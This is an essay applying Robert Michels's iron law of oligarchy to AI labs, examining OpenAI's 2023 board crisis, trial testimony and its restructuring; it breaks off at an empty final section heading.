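# Michels's iron law of oligarchy applied to AI labs and institutions

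## Michels's argument and how it extends to companies

The iron law of oligarchy is the thesis that every organization, however democratic its aims, comes under the rule of a few leaders whom its members can no longer control. Robert Michels (1876–1936), a German-born sociologist who made his later career in Italy, stated it in 1911 in a book known in English as *Political Parties*. He was writing about parties and trade unions, but sociologists have since applied the idea to charities, social movements and business corporations. It is also relevant to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because some of them began with a public mission and special bodies meant to hold managers to it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of all humanity. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, lets trustees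 with no financial stake in the company elect part of its board. People now ask whether these arrangements can last, which is much the same question Michels asked about socialist parties, although few writers on AI companies mention him.

### The German Social Democrats as a hard case

Michels's main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). He was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*. The SPD was then the largest, richest and best organized socialist party in the world, and in 1912 it won a third of the German vote. It promised to make an authoritarian state democratic and claimed to run its own affairs democratically already. Finding an oligarchy in a conservative party would have shown little, since conservatives openly favored rule by a few. A party committed to equality should have been the last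 to become an oligarchy, so when Michels found one in the SPD, he called it "a conclusive proof" that the tendency exists in every organization that pursues definite ends.

The SPD's egalitarian beliefs made it a hard test of Michels's law, but it was also huge, wealthy, disciplined and full of salaried officials, which made oligarchy more likely. Michels himself held that leaders' power grows with the size of the organization. We can infer from the SPD that egalitarian conviction is not enough to keep leaders under control, which is an important result, but we can infer much less about small or loosely built organizations. The political theorist Hugo Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*, adds that Michels saw the SPD as the party furthest along the road to revolution, and so assumed that every other party would come to resemble it. Michels therefore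 paid little attention to how the other European socialist parties were developing.

### How delegation becomes oligarchy

In *Oligarchy*, extracts from his book reprinted in a 1970 sociology reader, Michels calls organization "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong". A single worker is helpless before an employer, so workers must combine in large numbers. But large numbers cannot govern themselves directly. A thousand members already have trouble finding a room and a time to meet, and ten thousand cannot meet at all. Electronic voting has weakened this part of the argument more than the other part, which is that somebody has to settle daily disputes, prepare decisions and carry them out.

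Members therefore delegate, and at first they control their delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election. Before he could negotiate wages with employers, he needed written authorization signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts at any time, which was meant partly to prevent mistrust and partly to teach bookkeeping, so that any member could take over the leadership. Some early English unions went further and chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

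Such rules work only on a small scale. In *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, the organizational sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Shon Hiatt quote James Coleman's point that if every member keeps a veto, nobody can misuse the organization's resources, but the organization can do nothing without unanimity. As the work grows, it also calls for skills that a lottery cannot supply, such as public speaking, a knowledge of law and some grasp of public finance, so parties begin to train specialists. The SPD opened a school in Berlin in 1906 for people who wanted posts in the party or the unions. Of the 141 students whom Michels counts for 1910–11, 52 were already employees of the labor movement, 49 found posts in it directly after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labor, often with a grudge against the party that had encouraged them to study. In Michels's view, the school widened the gulf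 between leaders and members, even though nobody founded it to create a ruling caste.

Once experts do the work, the members lose the knowledge they would need to supervise it. They receive summary reports, while committees handle the important questions in private. The leader is still formally an employee who takes instructions from the members, but Michels writes that their control becomes "purely fictitious". This can happen without any change in the rules.

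By this stage in Michels's argument, leaders are hard to replace and know it. He names this indispensability as their main source of power, and he discusses at length the threat to resign, which looks like submission to the members but usually makes the members submit to the leader. When a critic proposed changing the rules of the General Association of German Workers in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign unless he was protected from such friction. The association expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a dispute with the rank and file over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Threatened departures also decided the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023.

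The last step in Michels's argument is that officials who once did party work in the evenings come to depend on it for their living. Tolbert and Hiatt quote Michels as saying that for former factory workers, "loss of their positions would be a financial disaster", so officials protect one another's positions. In parts of Germany, local leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the members seldom noticed.

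### Two claims, and what would count against them

Michels treated two claims as one, but they need separate tests. The control claim is that power passes to leaders from the people they answer to. The purpose claim is that the organization's goals then shift towards its own survival and its leaders' interests, which sociologists call goal displacement. Either could be true without the other, since leaders whom nobody can remove may stay faithful to the cause, and members in full control may decide to change it.

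Michels's later editions illustrate the purpose claim with the European socialist parties, which did not oppose the war in 1914 even though their doctrine required them to. According to Drochon, Michels attributed this to the parties' dependence on the national state. The party had become an "end-in-itself" and would not risk its existence. He did not accuse the leaders of corruption, and thought most of them meant well. The March of Dimes, an American charity that began in the 1930s, is a milder example. It raised money for polio research, and by the time a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, it had a full-time staff and long-term contracts for facilities. Instead of disbanding, it adopted the much broader goal of fighting birth defects. Tolbert and Hiatt say that studies of this kind hint at the leaders' self-interest without making it explicit. But fighting birth defects is a worthy cause, and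 the donors may have been glad to continue.

The control claim would be refuted by a large and lasting organization whose members repeatedly overrule or dismiss leaders who are united against them. The usual candidate is an American printers' union. New leaders replacing old ones would not refute the claim, since Michels allowed for that. The mere presence of leaders cannot confirm it either, because if any leadership counts as oligarchy, the law is true by definition and uninteresting. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset accused Michels of defining oligarchy this way, by treating every separation between leaders and followers as a denial of democracy. Evidence against the purpose claim would be leaders who give up money, growth or the organization itself when the stated goal requires it.

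Michels sometimes discounted evidence against his law. The Ruhr miners struck in 1905 against the wishes of their union leaders, which looks like an exception. He attributed the strike to a misunderstanding, because the leaders had threatened one for months and the miners believed them. When leaders gave way to members, he interpreted it as a precaution against younger rivals. He may have been right in each case, but a law that fits both members defying their leaders and leaders yielding to their members does not rule out much. Treating oligarchy as a matter of degree, as Tolbert and Hiatt propose, is more useful. They draw three measurable dimensions from Michels: how few people make the decisions, how long the leading group stays in place, and how insulated it is from control from below.

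### Weber's objections and the quality of the evidence

Michels dedicated the book to his mentor, Max Weber, who received an advance copy and replied in December 1910 with thanks and a list of objections. Drochon, who goes through the letter, thinks it contains most of the criticisms later writers have made.

Weber objected to Michels's belief that power is always conservative, arguing that the directors of the great industrial trusts and the Jacobins had both had a revolutionary effect. After 1917 the Bolsheviks made this objection harder to avoid, and in the preface to the 1925 edition Michels replied that Bolshevism was not a democratic movement. This reply defends the law by limiting it to democratic organizations, when it had been meant to cover all organizations. Weber's point has some weight for technology companies, since it means that an entrenched leadership need not be cautious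 and may be more radical than the people who are supposed to restrain it.

Weber also doubted that the interests of leaders and members must clash. Michels assumed, like the Marxists, that the workers were revolutionary, so he saw the party's turn to gradual reform as a betrayal by its officials. But much of the membership seems to have wanted better living conditions more than a revolution. If so, Michels's chief example of goal displacement partly shows officials representing their members. I think this is Weber's most damaging point.

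The third objection was to the idea of domination itself. A shoemaker has power over Weber because he knows how to make boots, and Weber has power over the shoemaker because he pays for them. Likewise, party officials manage the members but depend on them to vote, debate and pay dues. Michels can reply that the two sides rarely depend on each other equally, but he has to concede that the dependence is mutual.

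Michels's evidence was also thinner than his confident prose suggests. He was active in Marburg, a university town where, as the historian Andrew Bonnell has shown, artisans and independent craftsmen dominated a small party branch. Its many printing workers tended to defer to educated men, whose books they printed. Weber had already told Michels that industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant. Michels's picture of a docile mass in need of guidance may partly reflect his experience in Marburg. The famous English sentence, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", is also stronger than the German, which has *Tendenz zur Oligarchie*, a tendency to oligarchy. The thesis holds up best against its critics as a claim about a tendency, which can meet resistance and vary from case to case.

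### From members to shareholders

Tolbert and Hiatt extend the thesis to business using *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. The book describes how shares in large American firms had spread among so many people that hardly any shareholder owned enough to influence the firm. Managers could then run it as they saw fit and use it to raise their own standing and pay. The steps in Michels's argument apply to shareholders as they do to party members. Shareholders formally elect the directors, but they usually approve a list made up mostly of management's own people. Managers know the business and control what outsiders learn about it.

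Berle and Means documented at length how ownership had scattered, but their only evidence of a conflict of interest between managers and owners was a list of mismanaged railroads. Some later comparisons found higher profits where ownership was concentrated, while others found no such relation. So for companies, the purpose claim rests on weaker evidence than the control claim.

Economists replied that three things keep managers in line: pay in shares, the threat of takeover, and supervision by the board. Tolbert and Hiatt find weaknesses in all three. Managers paid in shares can trade on inside information. By the 1990s, most large companies had adopted defenses that make a takeover expensive. Departing executives also collect large sums whatever their record; Pfizer's chief executive left in 2006 with over $200 million after the share price had fallen by nearly 37 percent in five years.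 Studies of boards find that chief executives who have served for a long time, or who also chair the board, tend to be paid more and supervised less closely. There is only mixed evidence that outside directors improve supervision. Much depends on how one classifies the board. Berle and Means counted it as part of management, whereas Tolbert and Hiatt treat it as the owners' representative because that is its legal function.

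### What must change for an AI lab

Tolbert and Hiatt wrote before OpenAI existed, so applying their scheme to AI labs extends it. The main difficulty is that OpenAI was never democratic. It had no rank and file that elected the leaders and then lost control of them. Its nonprofit board legally controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive, but the directors chose their own successors. The intended beneficiary was "humanity", which has no vote and, unlike a disappointed investor, no shares to sell. If oligarchy means rule by leaders whom the people they serve can no longer control, OpenAI does not fit the definition, because the people it was meant to serve never had control.

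Michels's thesis can apply to companies only in a modified form, which replaces the members with the people charged with guarding the mission, above all the nonprofit board. The control claim becomes the claim that power passes from these guardians to the managers they supervise. The purpose claim becomes the claim that the mission then shifts towards the company's survival and its managers' interests.

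When Michels's argument is applied to a company's board, only its later steps can explain a loss of control: expert knowledge, command of information, the difficulty of replacing leaders, and livelihoods that depend on the organization. The earlier steps concern the size of the body and the apathy of a mass membership, but a board has no mass membership, and half a dozen directors can meet whenever they like. The argument also shows less in this form. A board that kept perfect control of its managers would still be a small group that the public could not remove. If power moved from the board to investors, the board would lose control, but not in the way Michels described, and market pressure might explain the loss better than organization does.

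The purpose claim is harder to test for OpenAI than for the SPD. Weber could ask whether SPD members wanted reform, and historians can look for evidence, but nobody can ask humanity whether it approves of a change in OpenAI's plans. Researchers can only compare the company's conduct with its written mission, and a mission as broad as benefiting everyone can be interpreted in many ways, mostly by the company's leaders.

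### From "inevitable" to "acceptable"

The law's best-known advocate in the technology industry is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who applies it to whole societies. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he summarizes it as "democracy is fake" and says there is always a ruling elite because "the masses can't organize" and only a minority can. In The Free Press's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he says that every society in history has been an oligarchy, and that its elite either has the population's interests in mind or does not.

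Andreessen credits his knowledge of Michels to *The Machiavellians*, a book by the American political writer James Burnham, but his account contains errors. He replaces the SPD with an autoworkers' union. More seriously, he attributes oligarchy to the masses' inability to organize, whereas Michels thought that the German workers had come to be ruled by their leaders because they had organized, which they had done better than anyone.

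Christopher Marquis replied in Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s Manifesto for Rule by the Few* that Andreessen distorts the theory to justify putting Silicon Valley's "builders" in charge. Marquis writes that Michels was not offering "a license for elite rule" but warning of leaders who dismiss the public as too ignorant to take part. Marquis is right that the book doesn't license elite rule. Michels ends it by calling democracy "the least of evils", and says that only a frank examination of its oligarchical dangers will help to reduce them. But Marquis is too kind in presenting Michels as a critic of leaders who dismiss the public, because Michels himself wrote on the same pages of the "perennial incompetence of the masses". Marquis is also a little hard on Andreessen, who goes on in the Fridman interview to praise the American founders for dividing power among the branches of government, which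 is a case for restraining elites.

Still, the inference that Marquis attacks is common, and it fails whoever makes it. Even if some elite will always rule, it does not follow how much power that elite must have or how hard it must be to remove, and laws and charters can affect both. Nor does it follow which elite should rule, since the iron law supports a regulator's claim to authority as well as an investor's. If anything, it counts against trusting the builders, because their companies are organizations too, and on Michels's account even well-meaning leaders come to put the organization first. Andreessen's distinction between good and bad elites illustrates the gap in the inference, because people gain little from recognizing a bad elite if they cannot remove it.

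Michels was pessimistic about rules meant to restrain leaders, writing that "it is the laws which gradually weaken, and not the leaders". But in the edition that English readers know, he also named two counterforces that democracy itself produces: the habit of criticism that comes with education, and competition between rival parties. Drochon found that by 1925 Michels had removed from the conclusion both the explicit list of these counterforces and every trace of the idea that parties might balance one another. By then he was moving towards Mussolini, whose rule he came to support. Michels did eventually come to see oligarchy as acceptable as well as inevitable, but he first had to cut this counterargument from his own book.

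## How OpenAI's board lost control to its management

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The episode is an unusually direct test of the control claim, because the board responsible for the lab's mission used its strongest power against the management it was supposed to supervise. The participants don't mention Michels when they explain what happened, so applying his argument here is an interpretation.

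Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, funded it early on and now owns a competitor, accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses spoke under oath, but most were also defending their own conduct.

### The board's powers on paper

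Six people sat on the board before the crisis. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) had founded OpenAI and worked there. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis, OpenAI's charter required directors to represent the interests of "humanity" instead of its investors. The board also decided whether the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of work. A majority could add or remove directors, and the board answered only to itself.

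OpenAI added financial safeguards in 2019, when it opened a profit-making arm to investors. The nonprofit kept control of this arm and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The operating agreement, quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, gave the mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

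From the start, the founders worried about one person controlling AGI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that this was part of the reason for starting OpenAI. He recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk, who wanted control, what would happen to it when he died. By Altman's account, Musk replied that it should perhaps pass to his children. Altman had a motive to tell this story, since he and Musk had competed to be chief executive, but Sutskever also testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive".

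The 2019 safeguards dealt mainly with money, so a chief executive could comply with all of them and still decide what the directors learned about the company.

The three outside directors also needed a fourth vote for a majority on the six-member board, so they could not act against the three founders unless one of the founders joined them. Sutskever eventually did, but he was in an odd position because he supervised Altman as a director and worked for him as an employee. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email from the weekend of the crisis in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, describes Sutskever as increasingly at odds with "his boss, Sam".

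### What the directors knew, and from whom

McCauley testified that she had thought the organization was well designed to resist investors, but that the structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that by 2023 she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. It adds that Altman didn't tell the board about a GPT-4 trial that Microsoft had run in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he didn't benefit from it. Mira Murati, then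 the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Altman disputes that he is dishonest.

This fits the step in Michels's argument where members receive only summary reports and lose the knowledge they need to supervise their leaders. The outside directors also served part-time. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever estimates that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings.

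The directors found a second source of information, but it was also in management. At their request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Murati, so the board had to rely on her word instead of Altman's. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and he admitted under questioning that he had not checked her claims with the colleagues they concerned. He had written about a model's safety review without knowing first-hand whether it had taken place.

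Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors. He feared that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it "not feasible" until a series of departures left a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If he judged this correctly, the board had little practical power to dismiss its chief executive before those departures.

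Critics on the board also risked losing their seats. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

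The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and named Murati interim chief executive, according to trial evidence recounted in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job. Their statement, quoted in Fortune (2023), gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company in protest.

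Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI over five years, moved faster than the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours the company had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and large numbers of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders, who would have taken over running OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was "very unhappy" about this and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

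Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They said they stood by their decision to fire Altman because his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him things were "very bad" and she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

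By Monday, November 20, employees were signing a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, where Nadella had offered all of them jobs. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to try to save the company from destruction. Field gives the final count as more than 750. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk Murati gave in June 2026, gives it as more than 700 out of about 770. On either count, over 90 percent of the staff had signed. Many liked Altman and also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that press reports at the time said would value the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever, who also held shares, testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

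On Tuesday, November 21, Altman discussed a new board with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in a text thread that appears in GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only holdover from the old board. Altman would return as chief executive but without a board seat. This was plainly a compromise for him, since he told the Microsoft executives that it was "bullshit" but that he wanted "to save this". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

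### The review and the fate of the critics

According to OpenAI (2023), the new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee a review of the events, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Altman, whose dismissal was under review, had proposed both of them as directors. That alone does not discredit them, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but the company published only a summary.

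WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust", not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or finances, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports. The directors said they could not trust the information they needed to supervise Altman, so the dispute about trust was also a dispute about control. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith" but had not anticipated the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The review found that the directors had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns, as Gerut (2024) notes in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Best of AI's *Review completed, Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*, which summarizes the company's announcement, reports that WilmerHale concluded that the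 board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it.

Altman then rejoined the board along with three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in the November text thread. Toner and McCauley responded in a statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

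Michels expected leaders to discredit their critics and push them out, as Lassalle's association did in 1864. After the board dismissed Altman, McCauley and other directors heard reports that he and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". These reports are hearsay, but by the end of the month three of the four directors who had voted against Altman had lost their seats. Sutskever left the company in 2024, and so did Jan Leike, who jointly led a team working on how to control highly capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. However, not all of Altman's opponents were pushed out. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

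### Threats to leave, in Michels and at OpenAI

Michels wrote that a leader's resignation is "in most cases a means for the retention and fortification of leadership". He cited Bismarck, who repeatedly offered to resign so that the aged German emperor would picture the chaos without him. Followers may give in without being persuaded. In 1904, when some Italian socialist deputies defied the party majority and offered to resign, voters condoned the defiance because they feared the expense of a new election and the loss of seats.

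Altman could not threaten to resign, because the board had already dismissed him. He did text Murati that he was "willing to just walk away if that helps", but a private message to an ally is weak evidence of a tactic. The effective threat to leave came from his staff. Michels described organizations that risked losing a leader or a group of deputies, whereas OpenAI's directors risked losing nearly the whole workforce. Altman therefore did not need unique skills, provided that enough people would leave with him. Michels allowed for this when he wrote that a leader's indispensability could be "real or supposed". He also asked what party could find capable replacements "between one day and the next". OpenAI's board went through two interim chief executives in one weekend and considered handing the company to a competitor.

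The threat could work only on directors who wanted OpenAI to survive. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Directors who agreed with her could in principle have ignored the threat, but Microsoft's offer made that hard to do. If OpenAI had collapsed, many of the same researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

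After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, the board had four members, so the three outside directors still had a majority even after Sutskever changed sides. They gave up their legal control because they could no longer use it to run the company.

### Bad preparation, or Microsoft?

A simpler explanation is that the directors blundered. Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got an explanation beyond the public statement. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. The directors had also not secured the support of Murati, their interim chief executive. By Toner's account, Murati would not serve unless the board first made its decision look legitimate, and she never told her team that her complaints had helped to cause it. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail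 and did not realize that her own choice would determine the outcome.

Some of the blunders followed from the board's dependence on management. Directors who rely on managers for information cannot investigate the chief executive widely without alerting him, so the board had a reason for secrecy before the dismissal. It had much less reason afterwards, when Altman already knew he was out. Employees deciding whether to sign the letter had heard only that he lacked candor, and specific examples and a willing successor might have divided them. Michels wrote that leaders always win against the masses "if only they remain united", and OpenAI's leaders were not united until Murati and Sutskever changed sides. The outcome was therefore less inevitable than an iron law would suggest.

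Others think Microsoft was the real winner. Musk's lawyers argued that the text thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it held no seat. Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, but testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft also did not get everything it wanted, since Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him "too risky a proposition".

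Microsoft's job offer would have achieved little if the staff had not wanted to follow Altman, and their threat to resign would have been weaker without an employer that could pay them and supply the computing power they needed. Management and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, needed each other and wanted the same outcome, so separating their influence would require a case in which they disagreed. If Microsoft's backing was decisive, the board lost control mainly to an outside investor, which is a different process from the one Michels described.

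### Did the staff overthrow an oligarchy?

The third alternative reverses the Michels reading by treating the board as the oligarchy. OpenAI had no members, but its employees were the nearest equivalent. Four unelected directors made a drastic decision without giving reasons, and over 90 percent of the staff forced them to reverse it.

Soon after the crisis, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas made a related criticism in *We need to democratize AI*, though they do not mention Michels. They write that the board was "so easily steamrolled" partly because it lacked legitimacy, which they define as the authority to issue binding orders. They say that any organization needs at least "deliberative accountability", meaning that those who decide must give reasons. OpenAI's directors gave employees and the public no reasons beyond the vague charge about candor.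 Landemore and Tasioulas take no side on whether Altman deserved dismissal. They propose citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account.

They are right about the missing reasons, but legitimacy may not have saved the decision, because even a board with an unquestioned mandate cannot stop employees from taking jobs elsewhere. Giving reasons publicly might have made fewer of them want to leave. Sutskever had expected the staff not "to feel strongly either way", which suggests that the directors had thought little about the people whose cooperation they needed.

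Michels would have doubted that the revolt was spontaneous, since he believed that the masses "rarely move except at the command of their leaders". Some evidence from OpenAI supports this. Murati, a senior executive, signed the letter first and called it "our petition", and Altman asked her whether it was time to send it to the board. But leaders can organize a protest that their followers sincerely support. As with the Ruhr strike, treating every revolt as the leaders' work would make it impossible for any revolt to be evidence against the law.

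The aftermath is better evidence. If the employees had overthrown an oligarchy, they would probably have gained some lasting control, such as a vote on the new directors, but they gained none. Altman, the outgoing directors and Microsoft's executives negotiated the new board among themselves, and it remained free to choose its own successors. The staff had been able to veto one decision, but only while the company could not do without them. The charter also said the board was supposed to serve humanity, not the staff, and the wider public had no part in the dispute.

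### How much one case can prove

Altman described the outcome fairly in a podcast interview that came up at the trial. He said that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he also pointed out that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successor. The board therefore formally made every decision, which closely matches Michels's point that control could become fictitious without any change in the rules. The control claim is right at least in holding that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive does not amount to control of a company.

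Michels claimed a general tendency, which one episode cannot establish. Researchers study this board because its defeat was spectacular, while boards that quietly replace a chief executive attract less attention. It is also unclear from a single case which condition was decisive. The board was inexperienced, Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, the staff stood to profit from a share sale, and Murati changed sides, all in the same week. A better prepared board facing the same investor, or the same board without Microsoft's job offer, might have won. Testing Michels's claim that leaders' power grows with the organization would require comparing the board's influence over several years. For the period before the crisis, the main evidence is Sutskever's testimony that Altman's removal was not feasible until several directors had left.

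## Whether OpenAI's purpose changed, and in whose interest

OpenAI's founding statement and later restructurings provide a longer record than the board crisis, which was too short to test the claim that a lab's mission gives way to the company's survival and its managers' interests. The wording of the mission has hardly changed since 2019, but the terms on profit and control, which bind the company more tightly, have changed at almost every stage.

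| Date | Stated mission | Limit on private profit | Charity's legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Advance AI to benefit humanity, free of financial obligations | No investors | Complete |
| March 2019 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Cap on returns; the charity owns the rest | Manages the business and governs any AGI |
| December 2024 (plan) | Charity to fund health care, education and science | Caps reportedly to go | None beyond a minority shareholding |
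| May 2025 (revised plan) | As in 2019 | No caps | Some form of control, details undecided |
| October 2025 | As in 2019 | No caps | Appoints the company's directors; can halt releases on safety grounds |

### A charity that needed billions

An open letter from the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) collects many of OpenAI's early promises. The founding announcement described an organization "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman said more bluntly in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million.

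OpenAI then adopted a charter with two commitments that can conflict. The first was to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI held that safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affected society. This made the organization's growth a means to its mission. The second was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first.

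Staying at the cutting edge cost more than donors would give. When OpenAI opened its profit-making arm in 2019, it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Altman later recalled somebody warning that in a nonprofit "not enough will happen" and in a for-profit "too much will happen". Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The cap was generous, but OpenAI said success would bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, and the nonprofit would own all the surplus.

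From 2019, OpenAI depended on investors, though it still ranked them below the mission. This is weak evidence of goal displacement, because OpenAI did need money to pay for computing, and a company that cared only about growth would probably not have advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity that controlled the business would exchange its control for shares and spend the proceeds on good causes. The March of Dimes also turned to a new cause, birth defects, but it did so after a polio vaccine existed, while OpenAI's charity would have turned to other causes before anyone had built the technology it was supposed to oversee.

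The open letter "Not For Private Gain" of April 2025 asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's plan to end its charity's control of the company. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They argued that OpenAI's mission was to make AGI go well, whoever built it, so no sum could compensate the charity for losing control of a leading lab. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. They also pointed out that the attorneys general can enforce a charity's duty to the public, whereas only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

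OpenAI replied that it needed the money. In a court filing quoted in the letter, the company said that every significant competitor could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. Some of OpenAI's investors had negotiated the right to take their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure. In a later statement, OpenAI said that the restructuring would let it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". The signatories had already argued that a competitive advantage serves the mission only if humanity is better off if OpenAI, rather than a rival, builds AGI. They wrote that the main reason to believe this was the charity's control, which OpenAI was proposing to remove.

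OpenAI was right that donations on the scale of its early years could not pay for a leading lab, and that a lab that falls far behind has little influence. But the need for capital is a much better argument for lifting the profit caps than for ending the charity's control. The letter had made this distinction, and later events supported it, since OpenAI completed its restructuring at a valuation of about $500 billion with the charity still formally in control. If the mission requires OpenAI to stay in front, the same argument can also justify almost any amount of growth, and it is hard to tell whether a lab is growing for its mission or for its own sake.

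On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. It also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps, explaining that they had made sense when a single dominant AGI project seemed likely but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain objected that controlling a public benefit corporation might achieve little, because its directors would have to balance profit against the mission whoever appointed them. The charity could dismiss directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice.

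### The structure since October 2025

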